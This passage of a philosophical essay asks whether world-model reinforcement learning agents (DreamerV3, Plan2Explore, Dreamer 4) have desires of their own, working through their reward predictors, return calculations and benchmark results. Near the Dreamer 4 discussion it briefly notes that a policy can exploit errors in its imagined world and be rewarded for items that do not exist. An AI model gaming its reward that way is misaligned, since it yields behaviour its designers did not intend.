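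Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) present DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. With a single set of settings, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human recordings or a staged curriculum. A player has to find or craft 12 items in sequence, with few rewards along the way, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on this task found diamonds, while the other agents tested got no further than tools such as the iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 achieved these results without training its policy directly on observed rewards.

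### How the agent trains

Hafner and colleagues call the policy the actor. It trains at the same time as the critic and the world model, in a loop.

1. *Play.* The actor picks an action from the agent's current internal state, without searching ahead. The agent stores its input, its action and the observed reward.
2. *Fit the world model.* Training replays stored sequences. At each step an encoder turns the input into a code, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier steps. From the memory and the code together, the reward predictor predicts the reward, another network predicts whether the episode continues, and a decoder redraws the input. A further network, the dynamics predictor, learns to guess the code from the memory alone.
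3. *Imagine.* Starting from a stored moment, the actor picks an action, the memory moves on a step, the dynamics predictor guesses the next code and the reward predictor outputs a predicted reward. This continues up to a horizon of 16 steps, with no input from the environment.
4. *Learn from the imagined trajectory.* The critic learns to estimate the returns. The actor becomes more likely to take actions whose returns were higher than the critic's estimate.

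This is what Murphy calls background planning.

The world model learns by reducing

world model loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss trains the model to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the input. The dynamics loss moves the dynamics predictor's output towards the encoder's code, and the representation loss moves the code towards that output, which makes codes easier to predict. A code that carries no information about the input is the easiest to predict, so Hafner and colleagues ignore these two losses once they fall below a fixed level.

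The reward predictor assigns probabilities to a fixed set of amounts, which are close together near zero and increasingly far apart beyond it, up to about 485 million in each direction. The predicted reward is the average of these amounts, weighted by their probabilities. If the amounts nearest to an observed reward of 1 were 0 and 1.72, for example, training would move the probabilities towards 42 per cent on 0 and 58 per cent on 1.72, which gives an average of about 1. This method lets Dreamer use the same settings for tasks whose rewards differ enormously in size. When the researchers removed their stabilising techniques one at a time, this was among those that mattered most.

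### Working out a return

The actor and the critic both learn from a return that DreamerV3 calculates backwards from the end of the imagined trajectory. Hafner and colleagues print the formula as

R_t = r_t + γ c_t ((1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}), with R_T = v_T

Here r_t is the predicted reward at imagined step t, v_t is the critic's value estimate at that step, γ is the discount and T is the last step. The flag c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the return relies on the rest of the imagined trajectory rather than on the critic's estimate.

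Take a trajectory of three steps with a discount of 0.9 and a λ of 0.5. The predicted rewards are 0 and then 1, the critic's values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and the episode continues throughout. The return at the last step is the critic's value, 0.5. Then

R₂ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.405

R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.405) ≈ 0.72

The actor's learning signal is the return minus the critic's value. For the first action it is 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, so the actor becomes more likely to choose that action again, although the predicted reward for the action itself was 0. The table shows what happens if the reward predictor outputs a different value at the second step and everything else stays the same.

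| Predicted reward at step 2 | Return from step 1 | Signal for the first action | Signal for the second action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.005 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| −1 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.995 |

If the predicted reward is 0, the actor learns almost nothing from the trajectory, and if it is −1, the actor learns to avoid both actions. The agent does not act in the real environment in any of these cases.

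The printed formula mixes in the critic's value for the current step, while textbook versions use the value for the next step. The textbook version would give signals of 0.63 and 0.18 for the first action instead of 0.52 and 0.07. The difference between a predicted reward of 1 and a predicted reward of 0 is 0.45 either way.

DreamerV3 uses a discount of 0.997. It also divides the actor's signal by S, a running measure of the range from low to high returns, but only when S is greater than 1. In a game whose returns range from 0 to 50, this keeps large returns from outweighing the small bonus the actor gets for varying its choices.

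### One output, two uses

Suppose the kitchen robot is a Dreamer, and its reward predictor outputs 0.7 for a full cup. That number is a forecast in the world model's loss, where training compares it with observed reward, and a reward term in the actor's learning signal, where the critic's value comes off it. (Strictly, the world model's loss compares probabilities, and the return uses their average, but both come from one output.)

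Comparing predicted reward with observed reward updates the world model. Training the actor on predicted reward updates only the actor, so the actor can't increase its returns by changing the predictor to output higher rewards.

A firm might pay its sales staff bonuses based on forecast sales. The finance department would correct the forecast every quarter, like any other forecast, but the staff would adapt their work to whatever raised it. If the forecast overestimated umbrella sales, for example, they would put more effort into selling umbrellas.

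Dreamer's actor learns from predicted rewards, so errors in the reward predictor can affect how the agent acts, whereas UNREAL never passed its reward forecasts to the policy. Hafner and colleagues noticed that a reward predictor and critic with random initial weights could produce large predicted rewards, which delayed learning. This probably happens because the predictor assigns a probability to each of a fixed row of amounts, and a one-in-a-million probability on the highest amount adds about 485 to the predicted reward. To prevent this, the researchers initialized the output weights of both networks to zero. Every amount then starts with the same probability, the positive and negative amounts cancel out, and the agent begins by predicting no reward anywhere. Without this change, the actor could spend its early training pursuing rewards that the environment never gave, though the random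 critic may have caused part of the delay.

The other detail, which limits the role of predicted reward, is that the critic learns from observed rewards in stored experience as well as from imagined trajectories. Hafner and colleagues added this for environments where reward is hard to predict, and they weighted its loss at 0.3 times the loss on imagined trajectories. Suppose the robot once earned 1 for opening a drawer, but its predictor still outputs 0 for doing so. If the critic trained on the stored and imagined cases equally often, and no other reward followed, its value for standing at the closed drawer would settle near 0.3 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.23. The actor doesn't learn directly from the stored reward, but its imagined returns include the critic's value, so it would learn to go to the drawer but not to open it.

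### The case that Dreamer has rewards of its own

DreamerV3 passes the first two tests more clearly than any agent discussed so far. Its internal states must hold enough information to reconstruct the input, so they represent much more than upcoming reward, and a full cup is a plausible P. Its learning signal includes the predicted reward as a reward term and subtracts an expectation from it. It fails the third test because a trained Dreamer chooses actions without using its reward predictor, but Arpaly and Schroeder don't require a desire to guide choice in that way.

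According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder was developing Fred Dretske's proposal that desires determine which states of affairs will drive reward-based learning. DreamerV3 fits this proposal closely. A full cup can affect the reward term of the actor's training signal only through the internal state that represents it. If that state left out the coffee, the reward predictor could not distinguish a full cup from an empty one, and predicted reward would not train the actor to pour. In Go, by contrast, MuZero's reward term came from the scoring program and would have been the same if the network had failed to represent the win.

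The contribution is also direct, because a full cup adds to the actor's signal through the reward term itself, as the juice did for the monkeys. Ground beans add to it only through what follows them, as the blinking light did. The cup is imaginary, but Schroeder's account covers representing P in thought as well as in perception.

According to the review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder holds that a signal is a reward signal if it follows the rules for a reinforcement signal, whether or not it comes from outside the agent. Dreamer illustrates this. If an engineer put a minus sign on the predicted reward just before it entered the return, the predictor would still forecast reward as accurately as before, but the actor would mostly learn to leave cups empty. In UNREAL, by contrast, swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" in the reward predictor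 made no difference to what the agent pursued.

Dreamer's predicted rewards can also represent the strength of a desire. In MuZero, multiplying every predicted reward and value by ten left the search's choices unchanged. In Dreamer, a predicted reward of 2 adds twice as much to the return as a predicted reward of 1, so the agent can want one thing twice as much as another. This comparison holds only within a task because of the division by S. Once returns are large, multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the actor's signal.

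Butlin reaches a similar verdict using his conditions for evaluation. On his account, a state can evaluate something by causing a learning update, such as learning to pursue or avoid it in future. A predicted reward for an imagined full cup causes such an update, so it meets that condition even though the agent isn't moving.

The case looks weaker under one way of training the actor. DreamerV3 uses a standard method that pushes the actor towards the action taken, in proportion to the learning signal. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which applies the DreamerV3 framework to agile drones, gives a simplified description of the actor's training in which gradients flow back through the imagined trajectory. This kind of training calculates how the return would change if an action changed slightly, so it doesn't need to subtract an expectation. On a strict reading of Schroeder's mathematics, an actor trained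 this way would learn from predicted rewards without constituting anything as a reward. But both methods estimate how to adjust the actor to get higher imagined returns, and it would be odd if only one of them gave the agent desires. A defender of the theory would do better to say that an expectation term is typical of reward-based learning but not essential to it.

### Corrected by the world

The best argument against calling Dreamer's predicted reward a reward is that training corrects it to match observed rewards, much as people correct beliefs to match evidence. Someone who wants coffee and finds the cup empty doesn't conclude that the desire was mistaken. But if Dreamer predicts a reward of 1 and observes 0.4, training treats the prediction as an error and lowers it.

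Philosophers describe this contrast as one of *direction of fit*. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, introduces it with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list doesn't match what is in the shopper's bag, the bag is wrong when the list is a shopping list, and the list is wrong when it is an inventory of what the shopper has bought. Desires are like shopping lists and beliefs are like inventories. By this standard, Dreamer's predicted rewards are an inventory, because when they don't match the observed rewards, training changes the predictions.

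*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) distinguishes a belief that P, which tends to disappear when its holder has something like a perception that P is false, from a desire that P, which tends to persist. Whether the state of Dreamer's reward predictor behaves like a belief or a desire depends on what P is. If P is "a full cup brings a reward of 1", the state behaves like a belief, since a few full cups without reward will change it. If P is "the cup is full", it behaves like a desire, since seeing an empty cup doesn't lower the predicted reward for a full one, and the actor keeps learning to fill cups.

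So the objection shows that the predictor contains a belief about reward, but not that it lacks a desire for coffee. To show that it lacks one, the critic of Dreamer would have to argue that no state can be both a belief and a desire.

The 2010 paper also warns that the notion of "something like a perception" is unclear, and Dreamer illustrates this. DreamerV3's encoder receives sensory inputs, but observed rewards enter only through the losses, as targets for the reward predictor and as part of the critic's targets on stored experience. One could therefore deny that the agent ever perceives that a full cup brought no reward. On that description, correcting the predictor is less like the agent learning that it was wrong than like a drug changing its tastes.

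The objection seems to me more serious when it draws on Schroeder's own theory. On that theory, an intrinsic desire must keep contributing to reward signals whatever else it remains associated with, which is why the monkeys' blinking light didn't qualify. Dreamer's full cup contributes to the reward term only because observed rewards followed full cups in the past. If those rewards stop and the agent keeps training, the contribution will fade, just as the light's would if the juice stopped.

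A defender of Dreamer can reply that the condition, as the Notre Dame review words it, concerns associations with representations of *other objects*. The monkey's desire for the light depends on the juice, which the monkey also represents. Dreamer's desire for the full cup meets the condition as worded, because it depends on a number that the agent doesn't take in as part of its world. But the condition is meant to separate what a creature wants for its own sake from what it wants because of something else, and one can reasonably think that a desire that lasts only as long as the rewards continue is of the second kind.

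De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that human wants are also open to correction. He compares reward signals to retinal signals, which the brain uses to estimate how far away an object is. The estimate is about the distance, not the retina. In the same way, he argues, reward signals help the mind estimate a quantity he calls basic value, and these estimates are what move us. Other information can change them too. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. If de Font-Reaulx is right, a state can be open to correction and still motivate, and the contrast between shopping lists and inventories is less sharp than it looks. Schroeder's defenders can't simply adopt this reply, though, because de Font-Reaulx gives up their claim that reward signals constitute what is rewarding.

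### States that both describe and direct

Millikan argues that some states both describe a situation and direct behaviour. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks, and they come and eat. The call describes, since it works properly only if there is food there, and it directs, since its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It acts on their behaviour directly, without their first forming a belief that there is food, recalling that they want to eat, and working out what to do. Millikan thinks such signals are more primitive than pure beliefs or pure desires, each of which is useless until a creature can combine it with the other.

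She defines the two kinds of content by function. A representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about what it represents. It is descriptive if its guidance can lead the user to succeed in the designed way only when some condition holds. The two contents can differ. For example, the hen's call means roughly "here's food now" and also "come here now and eat".

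In Dreamer, the training procedure for the actor and critic uses the predicted reward. The procedure gets the agent more reward only if steps like the imagined one really bring that much, so the prediction has a descriptive content: *a full cup brings 0.7*. Its function in training is to strengthen the actions that led to the step, so it also has a directive content: *do what leads to a full cup*. No separate desire turns the description into a direction. MuZero's search, by contrast, compares predicted rewards along several paths before it picks an action, which is closer to reasoning from beliefs.

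Teleosemantic theories, including Millikan's, explain what a state represents through its function. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if these theories count simple representations as both descriptive and directive, they must count *all* representations as both. If he is right, the pushmi-pullyu label would apply to UNREAL's discarded predictions as much as to Dreamer's, and we would learn nothing about either from it. Dreamer would still differ from UNREAL in training its policy on predicted reward.

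The number might also merely cause a change rather than direct anything. Ward (2026) offers a way to tell the difference in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. A heartbeat reliably causes oxygen to spread through the body, but it would be strange to call it a command to do so. Ward calls such states triggers. She argues that a directive state counts as a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome without being tied to one particular behaviour.

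The predicted reward for a full cup does well on this test. In an imagined trajectory that starts with whole beans, it strengthens grinding and then brewing. If the trajectory starts with a full pot, it strengthens pouring, and if the robot's arm has jammed, it may strengthen calling for help. The outcome stays the same while the behaviour varies. Ward's criterion probably counts the predicted reward as a representation, because it is useful to the agent only by favouring different actions in different situations. This holds even though a sceptic could say that it looks like a trigger, since the number always scales the adjustment to whatever action came before. Ward also thinks that people attribute this kind of content far too freely, and an actor's learned command to one motor might well fail her test.

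A post on The Brains Blog gives a biological parallel. Sugar and fat in the gut send reward signals to lower brain regions, and these signals need not be conscious. The post treats both pleasure and these signals as representations of how valuable something is to the animal, and explains their effects on decisions and learning by the information they carry. If that is right, brains also contain states that affect learning because of what they represent.

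### Lewis's argument

Some philosophers think that nothing can be a belief and a desire at once, at least in a rational agent. The best-known argument is in David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988), which defends the view, going back to David Hume, that only desires move us and beliefs just show us how to satisfy them. Lewis argues against the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) quotes a later remark in which he treats this thesis as equivalent to saying that some states "occupy a double role". Refuting the thesis would therefore seem to threaten Dreamer's predicted reward too.

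Lewis gave several versions of the argument. In the simplest, A is the proposition that the cup holds coffee, and Å is the proposition that it would be good for the cup to hold coffee.

1. According to the thesis, the strength of the desire for A equals the probability the person gives to Å.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This premise is known as Invariance.
3. The thesis must still hold after she learns A. So the probability of Å must be the same before and after, which means that A and Å are independent of each other.
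4. They can't always stay independent. Suppose she gives each a probability of 0.5, so the four combinations of true and false have 0.25 each. She then learns that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, with a probability of one third each. Å now has a probability of two thirds, but given A, its probability is still one half.

So someone who keeps to the thesis can't always revise her beliefs by the standard rule of probability, and Lewis concludes that we should give up the thesis.

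Lewis's argument doesn't carry over to Dreamer because predicted rewards are conditional. In the fourth step of the argument, the figure that stayed at one half was the probability that coffee is good *given* that the cup holds it. Similarly, a predicted reward is the reward to expect at a step if that step happens, so learning how likely a full cup is needn't change it. The trouble in Lewis's argument arises when a desire must also match the unconditional probability, and nothing in Dreamer requires that.

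A predicted reward is also an expected amount, not a degree of belief in a single claim. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness, the average of its possible amounts of goodness weighted by their probabilities, and that decision theory allows this. DreamerV3's predictor calculates the same kind of average from its row of amounts, with reward in place of goodness.

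*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) illustrates the advantage with two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, but you can't be twice as certain that it would be good, because a probability can't exceed 1. An expected reward can exceed 1, so a Dreamer agent can be sure that one full cup brings a reward of 1 and equally sure that two bring 2.

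The 2015 paper also rejects Invariance. In the decision theory Lewis used, how desirable something is depends on how welcome news of it would be, and expected news is hardly welcome. If you are nearly certain to survive the day, you won't be thrilled to learn that you will. In Dreamer, the actor's learning signal behaves like news, since it shrinks towards zero as the critic comes to expect the reward. But the reward term satisfies Invariance, since the predictor outputs the same number for a full cup whether or not the critic expected one. Arpaly and Schroeder measure desire by the contribution to the signal, not by the signal itself, so they have to say that Dreamer's desire satisfies Invariance. They therefore need the reply from conditional prediction and can't rely on the 2015 paper's objection.

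Two other replies are less useful here. Hájek and Pettit suggest letting what counts as good vary with the agent's state of mind, so that Å changes whenever her beliefs do. That would block Lewis's argument for people, but the observed reward that corrects Dreamer's predictions doesn't vary with what Dreamer predicts. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest, among other things, that the refutation may apply only to extremely idealised reasoners. Dreamer isn't one, but this reply would make its double state a symptom of bad reasoning, when that state is how Dreamer learns so well.

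A follower of Hume can still say that Dreamer's desire is in the training rule, which strengthens whatever leads to high returns, and that the predictor only adds beliefs about where reward is. The same reading seemed to fit MuZero's search. But the rule is the same in a Dreamer that learns to pour coffee and in one that learns to mine diamonds. If the rule were the whole desire, both agents would want reward, and pouring coffee and mining diamonds would be different means to it. This is coherent, but it attributes to Dreamer a desire for something that the agent doesn't clearly represent except by predicting it.

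### If one state does both

If the same state is both a forecast of reward and a reward, Arpaly and Schroeder have to qualify their claim that desires, unlike predictions, are neither true nor false. They could say that the state is true or false only as a forecast, just as one piece of paper can be an inaccurate inventory and a good shopping list. Dreamer's 0.7 for a full cup would then be inaccurate as a prediction of observed reward, but wanting the cup to be full would not be inaccurate.

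Alternatively, they could add a condition that no state counts as a desire if its function is to match a reward that comes from elsewhere. That would exclude Dreamer and restore the contrast between rewards and forecasts. But the theory would no longer explain desire purely by its role in learning. Two agents could learn in the same way from the same internal numbers, and only the one whose numbers were not corrected to match an outside reward would have desires.

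The predictor's double role has practical consequences when it makes mistakes. Suppose steam on the robot's camera leads its predictor to output 1 for empty cups. After enough imagined trajectories, the actor will reach for steaming empty cups. Real attempts then bring a reward of 0, and the prediction falls until it is accurate again. But correcting the forecast doesn't by itself undo what the actor learned from it as a reward. The actor will keep reaching for empty cups until new imagined trajectories, in which the predicted reward is lower but the critic's estimates are still too high, produce negative signals that gradually remove the habit.

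## Predictors cut off from any reward: Plan2Explore, Dreamer 4 and agents that have stopped learning

DreamerV3 plays while it trains, so observed rewards keep correcting its reward predictor. Engineers can remove this correction by letting an agent explore before there is any reward to predict, or by training it on recordings of other players and never giving it a reward of its own. They also usually stop training an agent before putting it to use, and after that no reward can change its weights.

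### Exploring without a task

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent built on the first version of Dreamer. In its first phase, the agent has no task and learns a world model from camera images while controlling a simulated body, such as a cheetah. Five small networks also learn to predict the encoder's output for the next image. They start from different random weights, so their predictions differ in situations the agent has rarely met. The variance of these predictions is the reward for an imagined step. For example, predictions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a feature have a variance of 2.5, which falls to 0 if all five networks predict 3.

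A policy learns in imagination to reach situations where the five networks' predictions vary widely, then acts in the real environment and collects data that brings those predictions closer together. A situation therefore stops being rewarding once the agent can predict it. Pure randomness also stops being rewarding, because the networks all come to predict the average outcome.

The full agent, which imagined several steps ahead to find novelty, later scored 784 points on the cheetah's running task, while a version restricted to novelty one step away from its stored experience scored 9.

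In one respect, this novelty reward is a better candidate for the agent's own reward than anything in DreamerV3. There is no outside reward for it to estimate, so the agent would pass even if Schroeder added the condition that a desire must not be such an estimate. It is harder to say what the agent wants, because no posture or movement stays rewarding for it. The only lasting P would be something like "I can't yet predict this". Schroeder's theory requires the agent to represent P, but as far as one can tell, the agent only measures it from its five networks.

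In the second phase the researchers supply a reward function and use it to label each step of the agent's stored experience with the reward it would have earned. A new reward predictor learns from these labels, and a new policy and value function train in imagination on the predictor's output. In the zero-shot version of the test, the researchers score the agent before it has practiced the task.

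Across 20 control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, Plan2Explore averaged 564. A Dreamer agent that received the task's rewards throughout averaged 695, and an agent whose model was trained on random actions averaged 342. The results varied a lot by task. Plan2Explore scored higher than Dreamer at making a one-legged body hop (433 against 337) but far lower at walking on four legs (183 against 921).

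Sekar and colleagues also tested one world model on several tasks. A Dreamer agent that had collected its experience while learning to run forwards did no better than random exploration at running backwards or doing flips. Plan2Explore beat it on all three tasks. The reward an agent has pursued determines what it has seen, and so limits which new rewards its model can serve.

### A new desire or a new agent?

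The reward for running backwards is the cheetah's backward speed divided by 10 metres per second, kept between 0 and 1, and the reward for running forwards is calculated the same way from forward speed. If the cheetah moves backwards at 5 metres per second in an imagined state, the backward predictor should output 0.5 and the forward predictor 0, although both read the same internal state. Swapping one predictor for the other therefore looks like a change of desire with no change in how the agent represents the world. This also fits Schroeder's view, as Pober reports it, that desires get their contents from the same capacities for perceiving and thinking that beliefs do.

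Sekar and colleagues describe the switch from exploration to a task in two ways. They write that "the agent" adapts to new tasks, but also that they train "a separate downstream agent" in imagination. The second description fits their procedure better, because the task policy starts from scratch and the exploring policy takes no part in training it. They could even have used one world model to train a policy that runs forward and another that runs backward at the same time.

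A person who wants to run both ways does have a conflict, because both desires feed one learning signal and compete for one pair of legs. An engineer could build this as well, by adding the outputs of two predictors:

reward term = predicted reward for running forwards + predicted reward for flipping forwards

A single policy would then have to find a compromise, and it would be natural to say that one agent wants two things. On this way of counting, a new predictor gives an agent a new desire if its output is added to the reward that the agent's existing policy learns from. If the predictor trains a separate policy, the result is a new agent with the old one's knowledge. Someone who thinks an agent stays the same over time because of its memory will say instead that Plan2Explore is one agent whose wants the researchers replaced all at once. The reward theory can't settle this, because it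 defines desire without specifying which agent has it.

### Learning from recorded play

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds by playing *Minecraft*. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its successor, Dreamer 4, without letting it play the game. They used 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected from paid players. The recordings include video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as mining a piece of wood. Training has three phases.

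1. *World model.* One network compresses each video frame, and a larger one learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. *Policy and reward predictor.* An extra input tells the larger network which of 20 tasks to consider, such as mining iron ore. From the network's internal state, a policy learns to copy what the players did, and a reward predictor learns to output the reward. The researchers take the reward from the event log, which marks the moments when a player completed the task.
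3. *Imagination.* Starting from recorded moments, the policy and the world model generate imagined trajectories, and the reward predictor supplies their rewards. A value function learns from these, and the policy improves on what it copied. The reward predictor and the rest of the network stay fixed.

The parts that handle the task receive the world model's state, but the world model doesn't receive the task. If it did, it might learn that players trying to mine diamonds tend to find them, and then generate more diamonds whenever the task was to mine them.

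Dreamer 4's value function learns only from predicted rewards and its own estimates, unlike DreamerV3's. The predicted reward is therefore the only one the policy receives during reinforcement learning, though a penalty keeps the policy close to the copied behaviour. After the second phase, no observed reward corrects the predictor, but the policy continues to train on its predictions.

Half of the training clips show a player completing one of the tasks. The researchers trained the world model's frame predictions only on the other half, which they had not selected for success. Otherwise the model would imagine success too often, and the policy learns from its forecasts. UNREAL's skewed sample did not cause this problem because its policy never used the forecasts.

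Dreamer 4 also uses only the sign of the learning signal to train its policy. In the worked example for DreamerV3, lowering the predicted reward from 1 to 0 cut the first action's signal from 0.52 to 0.07. DreamerV3 would strengthen the action about seven times as much with the higher reward, but Dreamer 4 would strengthen it equally in both cases. This is awkward for Arpaly and Schroeder's measure of a desire's strength, which depends on the size of the contribution to the learning signal. The size of a reward still matters in Dreamer 4 when two rewards compete. If the policy takes a route worth 1 as often as a route worth 2, the value function settles near 1.5, so the signals are −0.5 and +0.5 and the policy shifts to the better route.

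### What the predicted reward added

The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour games that began in random worlds with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of games in which an agent obtained each item.

| Item | Copying players, no world model | World model + copying | Dreamer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
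| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The agent in the middle column stopped after the second phase. It has a trained reward predictor, but its policy has never learned from the predictions, the same arrangement as in UNREAL. The third phase trains the policy on them, so the last two columns give an unusually clean test of the effect of training a policy on predicted rewards. This training makes no difference for easy items, but it raises the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 17 to 29 per cent. Dreamer 4 was also faster, taking 13 minutes on average to make the pickaxe when it succeeded, compared with 17 for the agent in the middle column.

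The diamond result is based on seven games. If the two agents had been equally good, Dreamer 4 would have found all seven diamonds less than 1 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably real. The larger gain for the iron pickaxe, from 0.6 to 17 per cent, came before the policy learned from any predicted reward. Obando-Ceron and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from MR.Q.

All of Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 agents found diamonds, but it is unfair to compare Dreamer 4 with them because they could practise in the game and craft items with a single command. Dreamer 4 had to use the game's menus with a mouse.

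During a real game, Dreamer 4 follows a list of tasks written by the researchers, which starts with mining 10 logs, making 20 planks and making a crafting table, and ends with diamonds. When the agent sees a log come loose, the reward predictor should output a high number if the current task is logs and a low one if it is diamonds. Switching tasks therefore takes only a change of input, whereas Sekar and colleagues needed a new predictor and a new policy. A person mines logs because she wants a diamond and knows that she needs tools, but Dreamer 4 mines them because they are the current task and mining them directly earned predicted reward in training. By the test that separated the monkeys' juice from their blinking light, it has up to 20 intrinsic desires, and the reason for pursuing them in that order exists only in the researchers' list.

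An uncorrected predictor is risky if the imagined world is wrong. When human players tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, they could complete 14, but the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds and items in the inventory sometimes change. The policy could therefore be rewarded for a pickaxe that existed only because of a model error, with no real game to correct the mistake. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes more generally how errors accumulate over imagined trajectories and how a policy can come to exploit them.

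Later work has partly restored the link to the world. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies inside a model that predicts video frames and rewards of 0 or 1. The system then feeds the improved policy's behaviour back into the model, because a fixed model fails most often in the situations that a changed policy tends to reach. MuZero's model has a similar weakness, according to He and colleagues. Another method in the survey, Horizon Imagination, generates several future frames at once, which makes longer imagined trajectories practical. A policy trained on those would depend even more on predicted reward.

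### When the weights stop changing

Engineers eventually stop training most agents. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation, and the practice of ending training comes from that view.

Suppose the kitchen robot's engineers freeze its weights and ship it. If the robot runs MuZero, it still uses predicted rewards to choose each action, as Schrittwieser and colleagues' agents did in testing. If it runs Dreamer, it acts from its policy alone, so the engineers could delete the reward predictor and the value function without changing its behavior.

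Representations of coffee no longer drive any learning in either robot. On Schroeder's theory, it seems that neither robot wants coffee, even if it did the day before and still makes coffee in exactly the same way. Pober's theory has the same problem, because it also requires cues for the cup to drive learning.

A desire can be inactive, as a sleeping mother's is, but on Schroeder's account the shipped robot doesn't have even an inactive desire for full cups. Schroeder writes that to desire something is to be so organised that representations of it, "if they occur, will contribute to the production of reward signals". The sleeping mother meets this condition because the signals would follow if she woke and thought of her children. The robot represents full cups all day and no signal follows. In Pober's comparison of a desire to a light bulb, the mother's bulb is switched off and the robot's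 has been removed.

The defence works better for an agent whose training has only paused. Even during training, a Dreamer agent learns nothing at the moment it sees a full cup. It stores the experience and learns from it later, when training replays it. If a delay of a minute makes no difference, it is hard to see why a delay of a year should. But then whether the robot wants coffee tonight may depend on whether its engineers plan to restart training next spring, and wants don't normally depend on other people's plans like that. Dreamer 4 is an even odder case because it never played a live game during training, so no diamond it found in live play ever contributed to a learning signal.

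A similar problem arises for people. Imagine an illness that leaves a woman unable to form new habits or lose old ones, but doesn't change her affections, plans or moods. Nobody would conclude that she no longer wants her children to do well. Schroeder could answer that her brain still produces the learning signal, and that the damage only stops the signal from changing her dispositions. His condition concerns only what contributes to the signal. But if that were enough, the engineers could give the shipped robot desires by making it calculate a learning signal after every step and then discard it. That is hard to believe, because a signal that can't cause any learning isn't really a learning signal.

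In the 2005 blog post *Is "desire" a natural kind term?*, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, writing as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, imagines the Unconditionable, who are born able to do everything that we have to learn and whose dispositions no reward can strengthen or weaken. When they are in a certain state towards B and believe that doing A will bring B about, they do A. They are disappointed if they fail and happy if they succeed. He also imagines the Creatures of Habit, who have reward systems like ours but act only through tics. A tic grows stronger if it happens to come before something they represent as a reward, but they never act because they believe that doing so will get them the reward. It seems to him that the Unconditionable have desires and the Creatures of Habit don't, which is the reverse of what Schroeder's theory implies.

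The finished MuZero roughly resembles the Unconditionable. It selects actions for what its model predicts they will lead to, and no reward changes it, though it lacks the disappointment and happiness that make Sinhababu's creatures easy to sympathise with. A Dreamer robot in training is closer to the Creatures of Habit, because representations of full cups strengthen whatever led up to them, but the robot doesn't consult a prediction when it pours. Its habits are still much better than tics, since they come from imagined consequences. Anyone who shares Sinhababu's intuitions should therefore be more willing to attribute desires to the finished MuZero than to the Dreamer that is still learning. Butlin's argument about acting for reasons supports the same conclusion.

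Schroeder can reply that the Unconditionable have something that merely resembles desire, as fool's gold resembles gold. A commenter on the blog post calls this sort of reply chauvinism. If psychologists found that all humans commit the gambler's fallacy and made it part of the definition of belief, a species otherwise just like us that avoided the fallacy would have no beliefs, which is absurd. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ability to learn is much more important than a fallacy. Still, a MuZero in training and a finished copy with the same weights search in the same way and choose by the same rule, so it would be strange if only one of them wanted anything. Another commenter wondered whether creatures like Sinhababu's were likely to exist. Agents with fixed weights now exist, and they resemble those creatures at least in behaviour.

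Another defence appeals to the agent's history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some action-based theories hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions, whether or not it is producing any now. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a history of learning or selection can give a system goals in roughly the way evolution gives organs their functions. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a state could likewise keep its function after training has ended.

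In MuZero, the predicted reward acquired the function of guiding the search and still performs it. In Dreamer, the reward predictor's function was to supply rewards for training. Training is over, so the state that still has a function to perform is the policy. Its function is to fill cups, because filling cups raised the returns that shaped it. Schroeder would probably call this a habit. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, one of his reasons for rejecting action-based theories is that habits also move us to act but are not desires. It would then be fair to describe the finished Dreamer as acting on habits that its earlier desires produced.

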